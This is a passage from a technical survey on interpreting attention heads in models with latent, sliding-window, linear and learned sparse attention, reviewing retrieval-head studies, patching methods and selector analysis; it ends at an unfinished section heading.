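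Dhruvil S and colleagues first measured how much of the latent vector the model uses. For each layer, they took the matrix that compresses the residual stream and counted how many of its singular values, starting from the largest, account for 99% of its energy (the sum of all the squared singular values). The average was 58.8 out of 128, or 46%, ranging from 44 in layer 6 to 88 in layer 15. They conclude that the latent vector is larger than necessary. The weights alone don't show this, because a direction with little energy may still carry something the model needs, and they did not test this by removing directions.

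#### Five induction heads in one layer

Dhruvil S and colleagues classified the 192 heads by recording attention on 50 passages of 64 tokens. They found five induction heads, all in layer 12. They suggest that the shared latent vector causes induction heads to form in one layer, because an induction head needs coordinated keys and values and both come from that vector. Olsson and colleagues had found induction heads in several layers of ordinary models.

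But the five heads had induction scores of only 0.19 to 0.25, so on average they placed at least three quarters of their attention elsewhere. The strongest previous-token head scored 0.97. Ordinary text may have lowered the induction scores, since many tokens have no earlier match, and the standard random-token test would have been clearer. Dhruvil S and colleagues also didn't ablate the heads to check that predictions depend on them, and their 64-token passages were too short to test whether a head finds a match thousands of tokens back.

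The comparison with ordinary attention is even weaker, because the study covers one model from one training run and has no model with ordinary attention trained on the same data. Dhruvil S and colleagues state these limits and advise against treating layer 12 as special in other MLA models.

The same measurements include each head's attention to the beginning-of-sequence token, which is rare data on attention sinks under MLA. The paper presents this data only as a plot.

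#### Content and position in the latent vector

Dhruvil S and colleagues then trained linear probes on the latent vector and on the full residual stream. At layer 12, the probes had these accuracies:

| Property | Latent vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token refers to a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the passage, in 16 bands | 21.7% | 37.2% |
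| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The latent vector contains less positional information than the residual stream, but it still contains some. The probe's accuracy was 21.7%, about three and a half times the 6.25% expected by chance with 16 bands. Even in its worst layer, the probe's accuracy was about 13%, twice the chance level. These results don't support the paper's description of 21.7% as barely above chance, or its conclusion that the latent vector holds only content and leaves position to the rotated keys.

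The perfect result for characters is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of tokens refer to a character. If only 5% did, a probe that always answered "no" would be right 95% of the time.

The figures for token identity matter more for finding copying heads, because a head can only copy a token that its values identify. Linear probes on the latent vector were 93.5% as accurate as those on the residual stream in layer 0, but only 35.2% as accurate in layer 20. Literal copying may therefore be harder in some layers than others, although a linear probe can miss information stored nonlinearly.

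#### The disruption measure

Dhruvil S and colleagues tried to find the layers whose latent vectors matter most. They added random noise to the embeddings of three early tokens and measured how much the latent vectors changed at each layer and position. They multiplied these changes by the drop in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 15 had the highest score, which they set to 1.00. Layer 12, which contains all the induction heads, scored 0.50.

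The drop in probability is the same for every layer in a run, so the scores within a run differ between layers only because the latent vectors changed by different amounts. Dhruvil S and colleagues call the measure correlational because it shows how far the noise spread through the model but not which layer's latent vectors the prediction depended on. Patching the original latent vector into one layer of the noisy run would be a causal test.

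The equations in *Through the Bottleneck* give every head its own position key, whereas DeepSeek's models use one for all heads. This may be a mistake in the equations. The paper reports that the cache shrinks by 81%, which matches neither design, since with these dimensions a shared position key would give 86% and separate keys 75%. If the heads did have separate position keys, they shared less with each other than the heads in DeepSeek-V3 do, which limits the comparison with DeepSeek's models.

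### Patching a shared latent vector

Replacing one token's latent vector changes that token's content keys and values for every head in the layer, which means 128 heads in DeepSeek-V3. Each head's key matrix depends on up to 128 of the latent vector's 512 directions, so four heads could cover all of them. An analyst therefore can't expect to find a change to the latent vector that affects only one head.

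To isolate a head, the analyst gives the replacement vector $z'_j$ to that head and leaves the original $z_j$ in place for the others. Changing only the head's value keeps its attention weights fixed and adds the following to its output at token $t$:

$$\alpha_{t,j}^h\, W_O^h W_{UV}^h\, (z'_j - z_j)$$

Changing only the key at position $j$ changes its score by the dot product of the pattern vector with $z'_j - z_j$, divided by $\sqrt{192}$. The analyst then recomputes the softmax for that head and uses the new weights to average the original values. Both calculations work in the absorbed form, and they separate a change in where the head attends from a change in what it copies.

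| What the analyst replaces | Heads affected | What changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| A KV head's key or value in GQA | Every query head in the group | Where they attend, or what they copy |
| The latent vector in MLA | Every head in the layer | Where they attend and what they copy |
| The shared position key in MLA | Every head in the layer | Where they attend |
| One head's key or value, rebuilt from the latent vector | One | Where it attends, or what it copies |
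| One head's output | One | What it writes at that token |

Patching the whole latent vector is still a useful first step. It tests whether attention in that layer depends on the information at that token, and it takes one run instead of 128. If the answer changes, the analyst can patch the heads separately. Their effects may not add up to the effect of the full patch, because later layers combine the heads' outputs and backup heads can compensate for a single change.

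Whether to replace the position key is a separate decision. Replacing the latent vector but keeping the original position key changes only the content part of the score. Replacing both also brings in any information about the other token that its position key contains.

### Evidence from full-size models

No one seems to have published an analysis of individual heads in a full-size DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM model. The evidence on heads under MLA comes from models more than 5,000 times smaller than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, tested on inputs of at most a few hundred tokens. Some of the large models, such as GLM-5, also combine MLA with a selector, which the small models lack.

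Converted models could provide a better comparison. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) presents a method for replacing an existing model's attention with MLA. Researchers could score and ablate the same heads before and after the conversion, which would remove most of the training differences that weaken the comparison between Pythia and Qwen2.5. Few researchers, if any, have published such a test, so an analyst with a list of heads from the original model should score them again after conversion.

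## Analysing heads in models with sliding windows or linear-attention layers

Sharing or compressing keys and values changes what a head reads from a token, but the head can still attend to every earlier token. In a hybrid model, many heads cannot, because sliding-window heads attend only to recent tokens and linear-attention layers keep a running state instead of the individual tokens. A fact from much earlier in the text can therefore affect the answer only through certain layers.

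### How far information can travel through windows

A head with a window of $W$ tokens can't attend to a token more than $W-1$ positions back, however well the query matches that token's key. With a 1,024-token window, the limit is 1,023 positions.

Information can travel further by relay. A head in one layer copies a fact to a token up to 1,023 positions later, and a head in the next window layer copies it onwards from there. After $L$ window layers, the fact can have moved at most

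$$D_{\max} = L\,(W-1)$$

tokens. Ten layers with 1,024-token windows give a limit of 10,230 tokens, and a fact 50,000 tokens back would need 49 such layers.

Relays are likely to do much worse than this limit in a needle test. The question usually comes last, so the model processes the tokens between the needle and the question before it has any information about the question. The relay would have to carry the needle forward along with everything else that might matter.

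RecurrentGemma-2B, which combines recurrent layers with attention over a 2,048-token window, shows some evidence of relays. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) hid the needle from the attention heads either while the model processed the prompt or while it wrote the answer. They concluded that the model can retrieve a needle from beyond the window only if the attention heads could reach it while the model processed the prompt. If so, some information about the needle must have moved forward through the attention or recurrent layers before the answer began. The model scored 3.7% with the needle hidden during the answer, compared with 50.3% normally, so relays accounted for few of the correct answers.

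### Listing the layers that can reach the needle

An analysis of a hybrid model should therefore begin by listing its layers and how far back each can reach. Dense layers can attend to a needle at any distance, while window layers can attend to it only if it lies at most $W-1$ tokens back. Linear layers can carry information from any distance, but only in compressed form. The search for long-range retrieval heads should start in the dense layers, which make up 12 of the 48 layers in Solar Open 2.

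Standard retrieval scores can hide this difference. A head that copied perfectly within a 1,024-token window, but never beyond it, would average roughly 0.1 on Wu and colleagues' needle tests, which is their threshold for a retrieval head. Analysts should report scores separately for each distance, or place every needle beyond the window.

Percentages of long-range retrieval heads should also be calculated over the heads in dense layers, since only those could do long-range retrieval. If a quarter of a model's heads are in dense layers and 5% of all its heads are long-range retrieval heads, then 20% of the dense-layer heads are retrieval heads. Random control heads should come from the dense layers too, because ablating window heads is a poor comparison. A window head's score can also change just because the first token, and the attention sink with it, has left the window.

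### What a linear-attention layer stores

A linear-attention head adds each token's value and key to a matrix, its running state, and reads from that matrix with the current query. Mamba-2, a state-space design that works in much the same way, also shrinks the old state at each step by a factor $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1:

$$S_t = \gamma_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t\, q_t$$

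Writing out the sum shows how much each earlier token contributes:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{j\le t} \Big(\prod_{i=j+1}^{t}\gamma_i\Big)(k_j\cdot q_t)\, v_j$$

With a constant decay factor of 0.999 per token, a token 1,000 positions back keeps 37% of its original strength, and one 10,000 positions back keeps less than 0.01%. The state also has a fixed size. Keys of 64 numbers can point in at most 64 mutually perpendicular directions, so once the state holds more items than that, looking up one also returns parts of others. Gated DeltaNet, the design in Qwen3.5, reduces this interference by erasing what the state already holds for a key before writing the new value.

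### Dense layers bring in most of the distant information

In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models that alternate dense layers with one other type of layer. Three of the six designs use sliding windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens, and the other three use different kinds of linear attention.

In trained models with 217 million parameters, they first limited one type of layer at a time to roughly the last 2,000 tokens. Limiting the dense layers made the models much worse at predicting words that depend on distant text. Limiting the window or linear layers made little difference, even though a linear layer's state can in principle carry information from the start of the input.

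They then trained probes to identify which of eight possible needles a 16,000-token input contained, using only the residual stream at the last token. In the model with 128-token windows, probe accuracy was 12.6% after layer 6, which is about chance. It rose to 39.2% after layer 7 (dense), fell to 33.1% after layer 8 (window), and rose to 76.6% after layer 9 (dense). The models with linear attention showed a similar pattern, with the main gains in the dense layers.

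### Smaller windows make retrieval heads form earlier

The window size also affects how the dense layers learn. Qiao and colleagues saved many checkpoints while training each model on about 21 billion tokens. At the last checkpoint, they measured how much attention each head in the dense layers paid to the needle from the final token of the prompt, and selected the top two heads. They then went back through the earlier checkpoints and measured how widely those two heads spread their attention:

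$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{t,j}\log\alpha_{t,j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to. In a head whose weights sum to 1, $H$ is 1 if the weight is spread evenly and 0 if it all falls on one token. They also measured how far the heads' query and key matrices were from their final values.

In the model with 2,048-token windows, the heads' attention stayed diffuse and their matrices approached their final values more slowly than in the other designs. The delay was visible more directly in a separate training run, where the top retrieval head's query matrix received little training signal for about the first 1,500 steps. The other heads in that model showed no such delay.

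Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". If a wide window already contains most of the text that helps to predict the next word, the model gains little from looking further back, so training does little to teach the dense layers retrieval. With a small window, more of the useful text is accessible only to the dense layers. To check whether this explanation fits the window sizes, they measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's predictions depend on tokens at each distance. The dependence was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens back and flat beyond that.

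The comparison between window sizes is good evidence that larger windows delay retrieval heads, because the models were otherwise closely matched. The explanation is plausible but less certain, since the measurements in Llama show only where useful text lies.

The model with 2,048-token windows also had noticeably fewer heads that attended strongly to the needle. This shortage may be temporary, because the count comes from checkpoints trained on 21 billion tokens, and after five times as much training the designs predicted words that depend on distant text about equally well. An analyst who finds few retrieval heads in a large-window model should therefore check how long it was trained. The evidence is limited to models with at most 0.66 billion parameters, which Qiao and colleagues trained on long inputs from the start, whereas most developers extend the context window later.

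### Gather-and-Aggregate heads

Retrieval can take two steps, with different heads or even different types of layer handling each one. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes a Gather head, which collects the content of a short segment at the segment's last token, and an Aggregate head, which later fetches that content from the right segment. Suppose a prompt contains the line "scallops:84" and ends with a question about the value of "scallops". The Gather head moves information about the key and the number to the line break. The Aggregate head then attends from the end of the prompt to that line break and retrieves 84.

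In Llama-3.1-8B, they found one head of each type, in neighbouring layers. With 20 pairs in the dictionary, the model answered 85.6% of questions correctly. Removing the Gather head lowered this to 76%, and removing the Aggregate head to 62%. The effect was much larger in a version without the later layers, where removing either head reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 66% to the 25% expected by chance. The full model evidently has other heads that can partly compensate.

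In hybrid models, the attention layers seem to perform the second step. Bick and colleagues tested Zamba2-7B, which has about six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer. They disabled nine attention heads at the last token only. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tests that require little retrieval stayed at about 70%.

They also ran the reverse test, on a recurrent model whose layers were trained one by one to imitate those of Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%. Putting back one of Llama's Aggregate heads raised the score to 44%, and putting back a second raised it to 50%. Replacing other whole layers mostly had little effect or lowered the score. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) builds on this result by using ablation to find such heads and decide where a hybrid needs attention.

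### Do linear layers contribute to retrieval?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether recurrent and linear layers contribute to retrieval. Michalak and Abreu removed attention heads from RecurrentGemma and Jamba-Mini-1.6, a hybrid with dense attention in four of its 32 layers, and found that retrieval depends only on attention. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) instead changed the linear layers of Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, and found that these layers build the query that the attention heads use for retrieval.

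| | Removing attention heads | Changing linear layers |
|---|---|---|
| Models | RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B, Jamba-Mini-1.6 | Qwen3.5 from 0.8B to 35B, Granite 4.0 1B and 7B |
| What stayed in place | The recurrent layers | The attention layers |
| Task | Repeat one needle from up to 4,096 tokens | Give the value of one key from a dictionary of eight |
| What the test can show | Whether recurrent layers can retrieve alone | What linear layers supply to the attention heads |

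#### Retrieval without attention heads

Michalak and Abreu kept the $k$ heads per layer with the most concentrated attention and zeroed the others. With all heads zeroed, every model scored zero on the needle test. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt, a technique that helps purely recurrent models, did not restore retrieval. These results are clear evidence that the recurrent layers in these models can't retrieve the needle on their own.

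The claim that retrieval still works with about 15% of heads is weaker. It refers to Jamba with five of the 32 heads kept in each attention layer, where the paper describes retrieval as near-perfect. But the paper also reports that Jamba's score declined as $k$ fell from 27 to 6 and then dropped sharply to zero. The method selects heads while the model runs, so even a perfect score would not show that a fixed set of 15% of heads is enough. A head that puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink also looks concentrated, so the method may keep idle heads and remove useful ones.

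The size of the drop on MMLU is also unclear. According to the abstract, the reduced model preserved 84% of its performance, but the loss given in the text is six points. If 84% is a share of the original score, both figures can be true only if that score was about 38. But removing all the heads lowered the score by about 42 points, which would put it below zero.

#### Linear layers that build the query

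Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on retrieval from short dictionaries, with questions such as "What is the value of mango?" In this model, each full-attention layer follows three linear-attention layers. When they cut the model off after a given layer, retrieval stayed at chance until they included layer 19, a full-attention layer that they call the reader.

They then ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They copied the output of the linear block just before the reader from the first prompt into the second, at the last token only. In 99% of cases the model now answered the first question, and the reader's attention moved to the corresponding entry. Copying any other block's output had no effect. They call the block before the reader the Address block.

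They recomputed the reader's attention with either its query or its keys taken from a run without the block. The reader picked the right entry only about half the time with the query from that run, but always did with the keys, so the block acts mainly on the query. Copying the block's running state just before the last token redirected 99% of answers, while copying only the block's input at the last token redirected none, so the state already contained the target.

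Their evidence about the first block, which they say encodes token identity, is less convincing. Zeroing its layers reduced accuracy to 1%, but it also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059, and a model that damaged would fail almost any task. A linear map applied to each token separately could replace the whole block without any loss of retrieval, so for this task the block only needs to pass on which token is present. Such a map can't move information between tokens, which means the link between each key and its value must form somewhere else.

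#### Why the two results are compatible

The measurements don't conflict, because attention heads can be necessary for fetching a value even if linear layers determine which value they fetch. The second study contradicts the broader claim that recurrent layers contribute nothing, but the first study didn't test that claim because it never removed those layers.

The results of Qiao and colleagues also fit this division of labour. When they limited the linear layers to about the last 2,000 tokens, those layers could still process the question and help build a query. Their probe tested for the needle's value at the last token, so it would not have detected the query.

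It is still uncertain how general the division is, because the two studies used different models and Zeng and colleagues tested only short prompts. But they found the same arrangement in Qwen3.5 and Granite, which use different linear designs. When they replaced Granite-1B's Address block with Qwen3.5-0.8B's, using linear maps to translate between the models, accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they removed the block without replacing it.

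### Circuits split across layer types

An induction circuit can be split similarly. Its first step, recording which token came before, requires looking back only one position, so a window head or a linear layer could do it. Some linear layers contain a short convolution that mixes the last few tokens, which might do this without any attention head. The second step, matching the current token with its earlier occurrence, needs a dense layer if that occurrence is outside the window.

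An analyst who looks only at attention maps could find the induction head and conclude that the model has no previous-token step. A better test is to zero the output of an earlier window or linear layer at the token that followed the first occurrence, then check whether the induction head still attends there. The repeated string should appear within the window and beyond it. Position schemes can differ between the layer types, so the previous-token and induction steps may respond differently to context extension.

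Attention maps can also make a circuit look more important than it is. When Zeng and colleagues removed the Address block from Qwen3.5-9B, the reader's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers took over. In Qwen3.5-27B, five linear blocks guide different readers. Removing all five left accuracy at 100%, which on its own would suggest that they don't matter, but copying their outputs from another prompt redirected 98% of answers.

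### Intervening on a running state

The expanded sum above gives each earlier token an effective weight, even though a running state has no softmax weights to edit. Unlike softmax weights, effective weights can be negative and don't sum to 1. The same expansion works for Gated DeltaNet, although a token's weight there also depends on every key after it.

Bick and colleagues used such maps to test whether Mamba models also gather and aggregate. They cut the models down to the layers needed for MMLU, kept only the proposed heads in the last two layers, and blocked every contribution that did not fit the pattern. The models kept their accuracy. Their maps were smoother than Llama's, with more weight on neighbouring tokens, and they needed more heads to do the same job.

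| Intervention | What it tests | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero a linear layer's output | Whether the model needs the layer | Check the damage on ordinary text |
| Copy its output at the last token from another prompt | Whether that output determines what the model retrieves | Use prompts that differ only in the question |
| Copy its state just before the last token | Whether the state contains the target | Keep the rest of the prompts identical, since the state reflects everything before that point |
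| Restart the state a fixed distance back | Whether the layer carries older information | Leave enough text for the question |
| Skip the state update at the needle's tokens | Whether this layer stored the needle there | Later tokens may already contain the needle's information |
| Mask the effective weights | Whether a proposed pattern is sufficient | Compare with a mask of the same size elsewhere |

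These interventions should cover a whole run of linear layers as well as single layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, copying the output of any one layer in the Address block redirected no answers, while copying all three redirected 99%. In Granite-1B, copying the output of just one layer in the block redirected 93%.

### Models that mix attention types within a layer

Some models assign attention types head by head, so the components that can reach the needle have to be listed by head instead of by layer. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-1.7B into such a model. To choose which heads should keep dense attention, they patched in each head's output from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the model's preference for the right answer fell. They held later attention outputs fixed so that other heads could not compensate. They then used a similar test to find earlier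 heads that supply information to the important ones.

Of the 448 heads, 29 (about 6.5%) were critical for long-range retrieval. They were scattered across the model, and ten layers contained both a critical head and several replaceable ones. Ablating the top few heads removed most of the model's retrieval ability, far more than ablating random heads did.

Tan and colleagues then kept dense attention in a quarter of the heads and gave the rest Gated DeltaNet. They compared several ways of choosing that quarter, on single-needle tests of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens:

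| Heads that keep dense attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked in the whole model | 81.7% |
| Highest-ranked within each layer | 65.2% |
| The same positions in every layer | 62.6% |
| Random across the whole model | 33.0% |

This is good evidence that the choice of heads matters when converting a trained model. The size of the advantage may be specific to these tests, because Tan and colleagues used the same kinds of needle task to rank the heads. When Qiao and colleagues trained models from scratch, they found no benefit from mixing attention types within a layer, and the models learned to use distant text more slowly. The two results are compatible because a new model can develop retrieval heads wherever it has dense attention, while a converted model already has them in particular places.

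The ranking comes from the original dense model and does not fully predict which heads the converted model needs. When Tan and colleagues kept dense attention in only the highest-ranked eighth of the heads, accuracy on the same long tests was 58.1%. It rose to 81.0% when they replaced some of those heads with lower-ranked ones so that every layer had at least one dense head.

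## Reading the learned selector in sparse attention

In a hybrid model, the architecture fixes which heads can reach a distant token. With learned sparse attention, this depends on the input, because a trained selector picks a new set of tokens for each query. A retrieval head can therefore miss the needle either because its query doesn't match the needle's key or because the selector left the needle out. An attention plot looks much the same in both cases, so the analyst has to study the selector separately.

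### How DeepSeek's indexer scores tokens

DeepSeek calls its selector the indexer. It has its own queries and keys, separate from those of the attention heads. For the current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the score as

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j=1}^{H^I} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\big(q^I_{t,j}\cdot k^I_s\big)$$

Here $H^I$ is the number of indexer heads. The current token supplies a query and a weight $w_{t,j}$ for each head, while the earlier token supplies one key that all the heads share. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two indexer heads have weights of 0.5 and 2. Token A has dot products of 4 and −3 with their queries, so it scores 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0 = 2. Token B has dot products of 1 and 1, so it scores 2.5 and ranks higher. DeepSeek chose ReLU for speed, but the formula also suits analysis because the score is a sum with one term per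 indexer head, which shows which indexer heads brought a token into the selection.

The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all its attention heads attend only to those. That is about 1.6% of an input of 131,072 tokens and 0.2% of a million. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the indexer excludes nothing, so a test with a short prompt measures ordinary dense attention.

### Training the indexer to imitate the heads

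DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model with dense attention, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. In the first training stage, the heads still attended to every token and only the indexer learned. Its target was the layer's combined attention, which is the sum of the weights over all $H$ heads, rescaled to add up to 1:

$$p_{t,s} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^h_{t,s}$$

The loss used KL divergence to measure how much the softmax of the indexer's scores differed from this target. This stage ran for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens.

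In the second stage, DeepSeek switched the selection on and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The main model learned only from the next-token prediction loss, while the indexer still learned only from the KL divergence, now calculated over just the tokens it had selected.

The indexer therefore learns to select the tokens the heads attend to, which aren't necessarily the tokens needed for the answer. In the second stage, if the indexer leaves out an important token, that token doesn't appear in the indexer's loss, so nothing directly corrects the omission.

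### Why a shared selection can fail a single head

All heads in a layer share one selection because the hardware is more efficient when each stored latent vector serves every head at once. The selector's training target averages over the heads, so a token that matters to only one of them has little influence. In DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 128 heads per layer, a token that gets 2% of one head's attention weight and none from the others makes up 0.016% of the target.

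If the indexer ranked tokens exactly as the target does, heads that concentrate on a few tokens would still be safe. A token can miss the top $k$ only if at least $k$ others have a share as large as its own, so its share is at most $1/(k+1)$. Its weight in any one head is then at most

$$\alpha^h_{t,s} \le \frac{H}{k+1} = \frac{128}{2049} \approx 6.2\%$$

An indexer that matched its target exactly would always select a needle that receives 30% of a head's weight. It could still drop relevant tokens if the head spread its weight over hundreds of them, or drop the needle if the head put 97% of its weight on an attention sink and only 2% on the needle. Real indexers only approximate the target, so they can also drop tokens that receive more weight.

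*Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (Fu, Wang and Li, 2026) describes a design in which each head has its own history. A router sends each token to a few heads, and each head stores only the tokens routed to it. If each token goes to 8 of 32 heads, for example, each head stores about a quarter of the input. Routing happens when the token arrives, so if a needle isn't sent to a head, that head can't retrieve it later, whatever the question is.

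### Selecting blocks instead of tokens

Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) divides the input into blocks and averages the keys in each. A block's score is the dot product of the query with the block's average key, as *Accelerating Mixture of Block Attention via Dynamic Routing* (2026) explains. MoBA always selects the query's own block. Attention then uses the original keys of all the tokens in the selected blocks.

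A dot product with an average key equals the average of the individual dot products, so a block with one strong match can still get a low score. Take two blocks of 64 tokens. In the first, one token has an attention score of 10 and the rest have 0, which averages 0.16. In the second, every token has a score of 1. MoBA ranks the second block higher, although dense attention would give the first 99% of their combined weight. Xiao, Guo and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical model of this problem in *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention*. It predicts that smaller blocks better separate relevant from irrelevant text. When they trained both kinds of model from scratch, their improved models matched those with dense attention.

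*Native Sparse Attention* (2025) (NSA) combines three branches. One attends to compressed blocks, one to the original tokens in selected blocks, and one to a sliding window. Learned gates weight the three outputs before the layer adds them:

$$o_t = g_t^{\text{cmp}}\,o_t^{\text{cmp}} + g_t^{\text{slc}}\,o_t^{\text{slc}} + g_t^{\text{win}}\,o_t^{\text{win}}$$

The attention scores from the compressed branch also determine which blocks the second branch selects. A token can affect the output through more than one branch, so an analyst should add up its gated contributions across branches before comparing tokens.

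The source of the selector's queries also affects patching experiments. MoBA and NSA reuse the attention's own queries and keys, so patching a head's query can change the selection as well as the attention weights. In DeepSeek's design, patching a head's query leaves the selection in that layer unchanged, but patching the residual stream before the layer can change both the selection and the attention weights.

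### When an entry covers several tokens

According to *AttentionIndex* (2026), models that compress keys, such as DeepSeek-V4, apply the same index score to the compressed entries. Since V4 also keeps a window of uncompressed tokens, a single row of attention weights contains both weights on single tokens and weights on groups of tokens.

If each entry merged four tokens, a weight of 0.6 on an entry would be the weight of all four together. It wouldn't show whether the head responded to one of them or to a combination, so splitting it equally, 0.15 each, would be arbitrary.

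This also weakens the standard test for induction heads, which checks whether a head attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token. If each entry covers four consecutive tokens and entries don't overlap, the earlier occurrence and the token after it lie in the same entry three times out of four. A head that only looks for copies of the current token would score almost as well as an induction head. The analyst should therefore count only the cases where an entry boundary separates the two tokens. The analyst can find out which token in an entry matters by changing one token at a time and rerunning the model.

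### Gradients do not pass through the selection

Suppose the lowest score in the selection is 3.1 and the needle's score is 3.0. A tiny change to the needle's vector leaves it outside the selection, so no head in the layer changes its output and the gradient along this path is zero. A larger change that added 0.2 to the needle's score would bring it into the selection and could change the answer.

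Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many activation patches at once. In a sparse layer, it assigns no effect to the direct path from an excluded token to a head, or to the selector's choice of the other tokens. The excluded token can still have an estimated effect through another layer, or through a selected token that had already taken in its information. A non-zero total for the excluded token therefore doesn't show that the method has accounted for the selector.

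Activation patching avoids this problem because it makes the full change and reruns the model. The analyst can also run each patch twice, once with the selection fixed to the original tokens and once with the selector choosing again. When the selection is fixed, the patch can change only the attention weights and the values, so the difference between the two runs is the effect of the changed selection.

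Some designs let the language-modelling loss train the selector. HiLS, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, adds a landmark token to each chunk of text and uses it to build a summary key. From this key, the model estimates how much total attention the chunk would receive. If $\hat Z_{t,u}$ is that estimate for chunk $u$, and $s_{t,j}$ is the ordinary attention score of token $j$ in the chunk, the token's weight among the selected chunks is

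$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\hat Z_{t,u}}{\sum_{u'}\hat Z_{t,u'}}\cdot\frac{\exp(s_{t,j})}{\sum_{i\in u}\exp(s_{t,i})}$$

The estimates are part of the attention weights, so gradients from next-token prediction can improve them. But HiLS still selects only the top k chunks, and the others get no weight. Gradient-based attribution can therefore show how the estimates divided attention among the selected chunks, but it misses the excluded ones.

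*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (2025) compared variants of such chunk-based models to find out which components matter. The best design used a nonlinear encoder with a special summary token for each chunk, and it enforced sparse selection during pretraining. It also sent retrieved information along a separate residual path so that local information did not override it. Models trained on 4,000-token inputs worked on tests of up to 32 million tokens. These ablations are causal evidence about the design, but they don't explain why a trained selector picks a particular chunk. An analyst who follows only the ordinary residual stream would also miss part of what the attention retrieved, because that information travels along the separate path.

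### Recording the selection and measuring what each head loses

The first step in reading a selector is to record which tokens it picks at each layer for the queries of interest, such as the last token of the question. Recording the index scores as well shows whether an excluded token narrowly missed the cut-off. The analyst should run the indexer at its normal numerical precision. DeepSeek trained V4's indexer to work with four-bit numbers, so a more precise recalculation could move tokens across the cut-off.

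The next step is to compute the attention weights that each head would have without the selection, and add up the share that falls on the selected set $\mathcal{S}_t$:

$$C_h(t) = \sum_{s\in\mathcal{S}_t}\alpha^{h,\text{dense}}_{t,s}$$

The analyst should report this coverage per head. In a layer of 128 heads, the average can be 95% when one head keeps none of its attention mass and the others keep almost 96%. The analyst should also compute coverage without the sink, because the head with 97% of its weight on the sink and 2% on the needle has at least 97% coverage even if the selection includes the sink but not the needle.

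Dense attention weights are hypothetical in a model that has adapted to sparse attention. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the analyst can also compare each head with the same head in V3.1-Terminus, because the two architectures differ only in the indexer.

### Forcing tokens in or out

Recording the selection shows which tokens the heads could use, but not which ones the answer depends on. To test whether it depends on the needle, the analyst can force the needle out of the selection and let the next-ranked token replace it, or force it in and drop the lowest-ranked token, so that the number of selected tokens stays constant. A good control is to make the same swap with an irrelevant token that has a similar index score. The test should cover single layers and all sparse layers together, since the needle's information may also arrive through other layers.

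| Change | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Force the needle in | The answer becomes correct | The selector caused the failure |
| Force the needle in | The heads give it almost no weight | Their queries don't match the needle's key |
| Force the needle in | The heads attend to it, but the answer stays wrong | The failure comes after attention, or the heads copy the wrong information |
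| Force the needle out | The answer becomes wrong | The model needs direct access to the needle in those layers |
| Force the needle out | The answer stays correct | Other tokens or layers already carry the information |

Nobody seems to have published results from forcing single tokens into or out of a DeepSeek-style selection. The closest experiments replace a layer's whole selection with another layer's.

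### What selection maps have shown

The most detailed published maps of what a learned selector picks are in *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan. The researchers gave a model 78 nearly identical lines, each linking a long random key to a long random value, and asked for the value in one of them, the needle line. Their version of the indexer always keeps the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024, and picks about a thousand others. For the question's tokens at one layer, it picked 58% of the tokens in the needle line, against an average of 22% across all lines. Within the needle line, it picked the key, the value and the "is:" between them more often than the other tokens.

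This suggests that the indexer matches the key in the question to the right line instead of picking lines at random. But the result comes from one prompt of about 6,000 tokens, so the 2,048 selected tokens covered around a third of the text. Selecting that many from a million is far harder. Zan and colleagues also locate the needle at around token 1,000, but their shortened version of the prompt shows it four lines from the end, where the fixed window would cover it. They didn't remove the selected tokens to see whether the answer changed, so the maps are correlational.

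On the same prompt, the selection contained only 56% to 66% of the 2,048 tokens that dense attention ranked highest, but it covered 95% to 98% of the attention mass. Zan and colleagues take this as evidence that the selection keeps the few tokens that dominate attention. But these figures are averages over heads, and the fixed part of the selection accounts for much of the coverage. In a dense LongCat model, the first 16 tokens and the recent window together held about 83% of the attention mass on other documents. If the same share applied here, the rest of the selection would cover only about 71% to 88% of the remaining attention mass.

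*LISA* (2026) plots the selector's top 256 tokens for two reasoning examples. The selector mostly picked recent tokens, along with punctuation and attention sinks. The paper describes these plots as illustrative and leaves a quantitative comparison to future work. An analyst who sees a token selected should therefore check whether the selector still picks that position when the text there is irrelevant.

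### Comparing selections across layers

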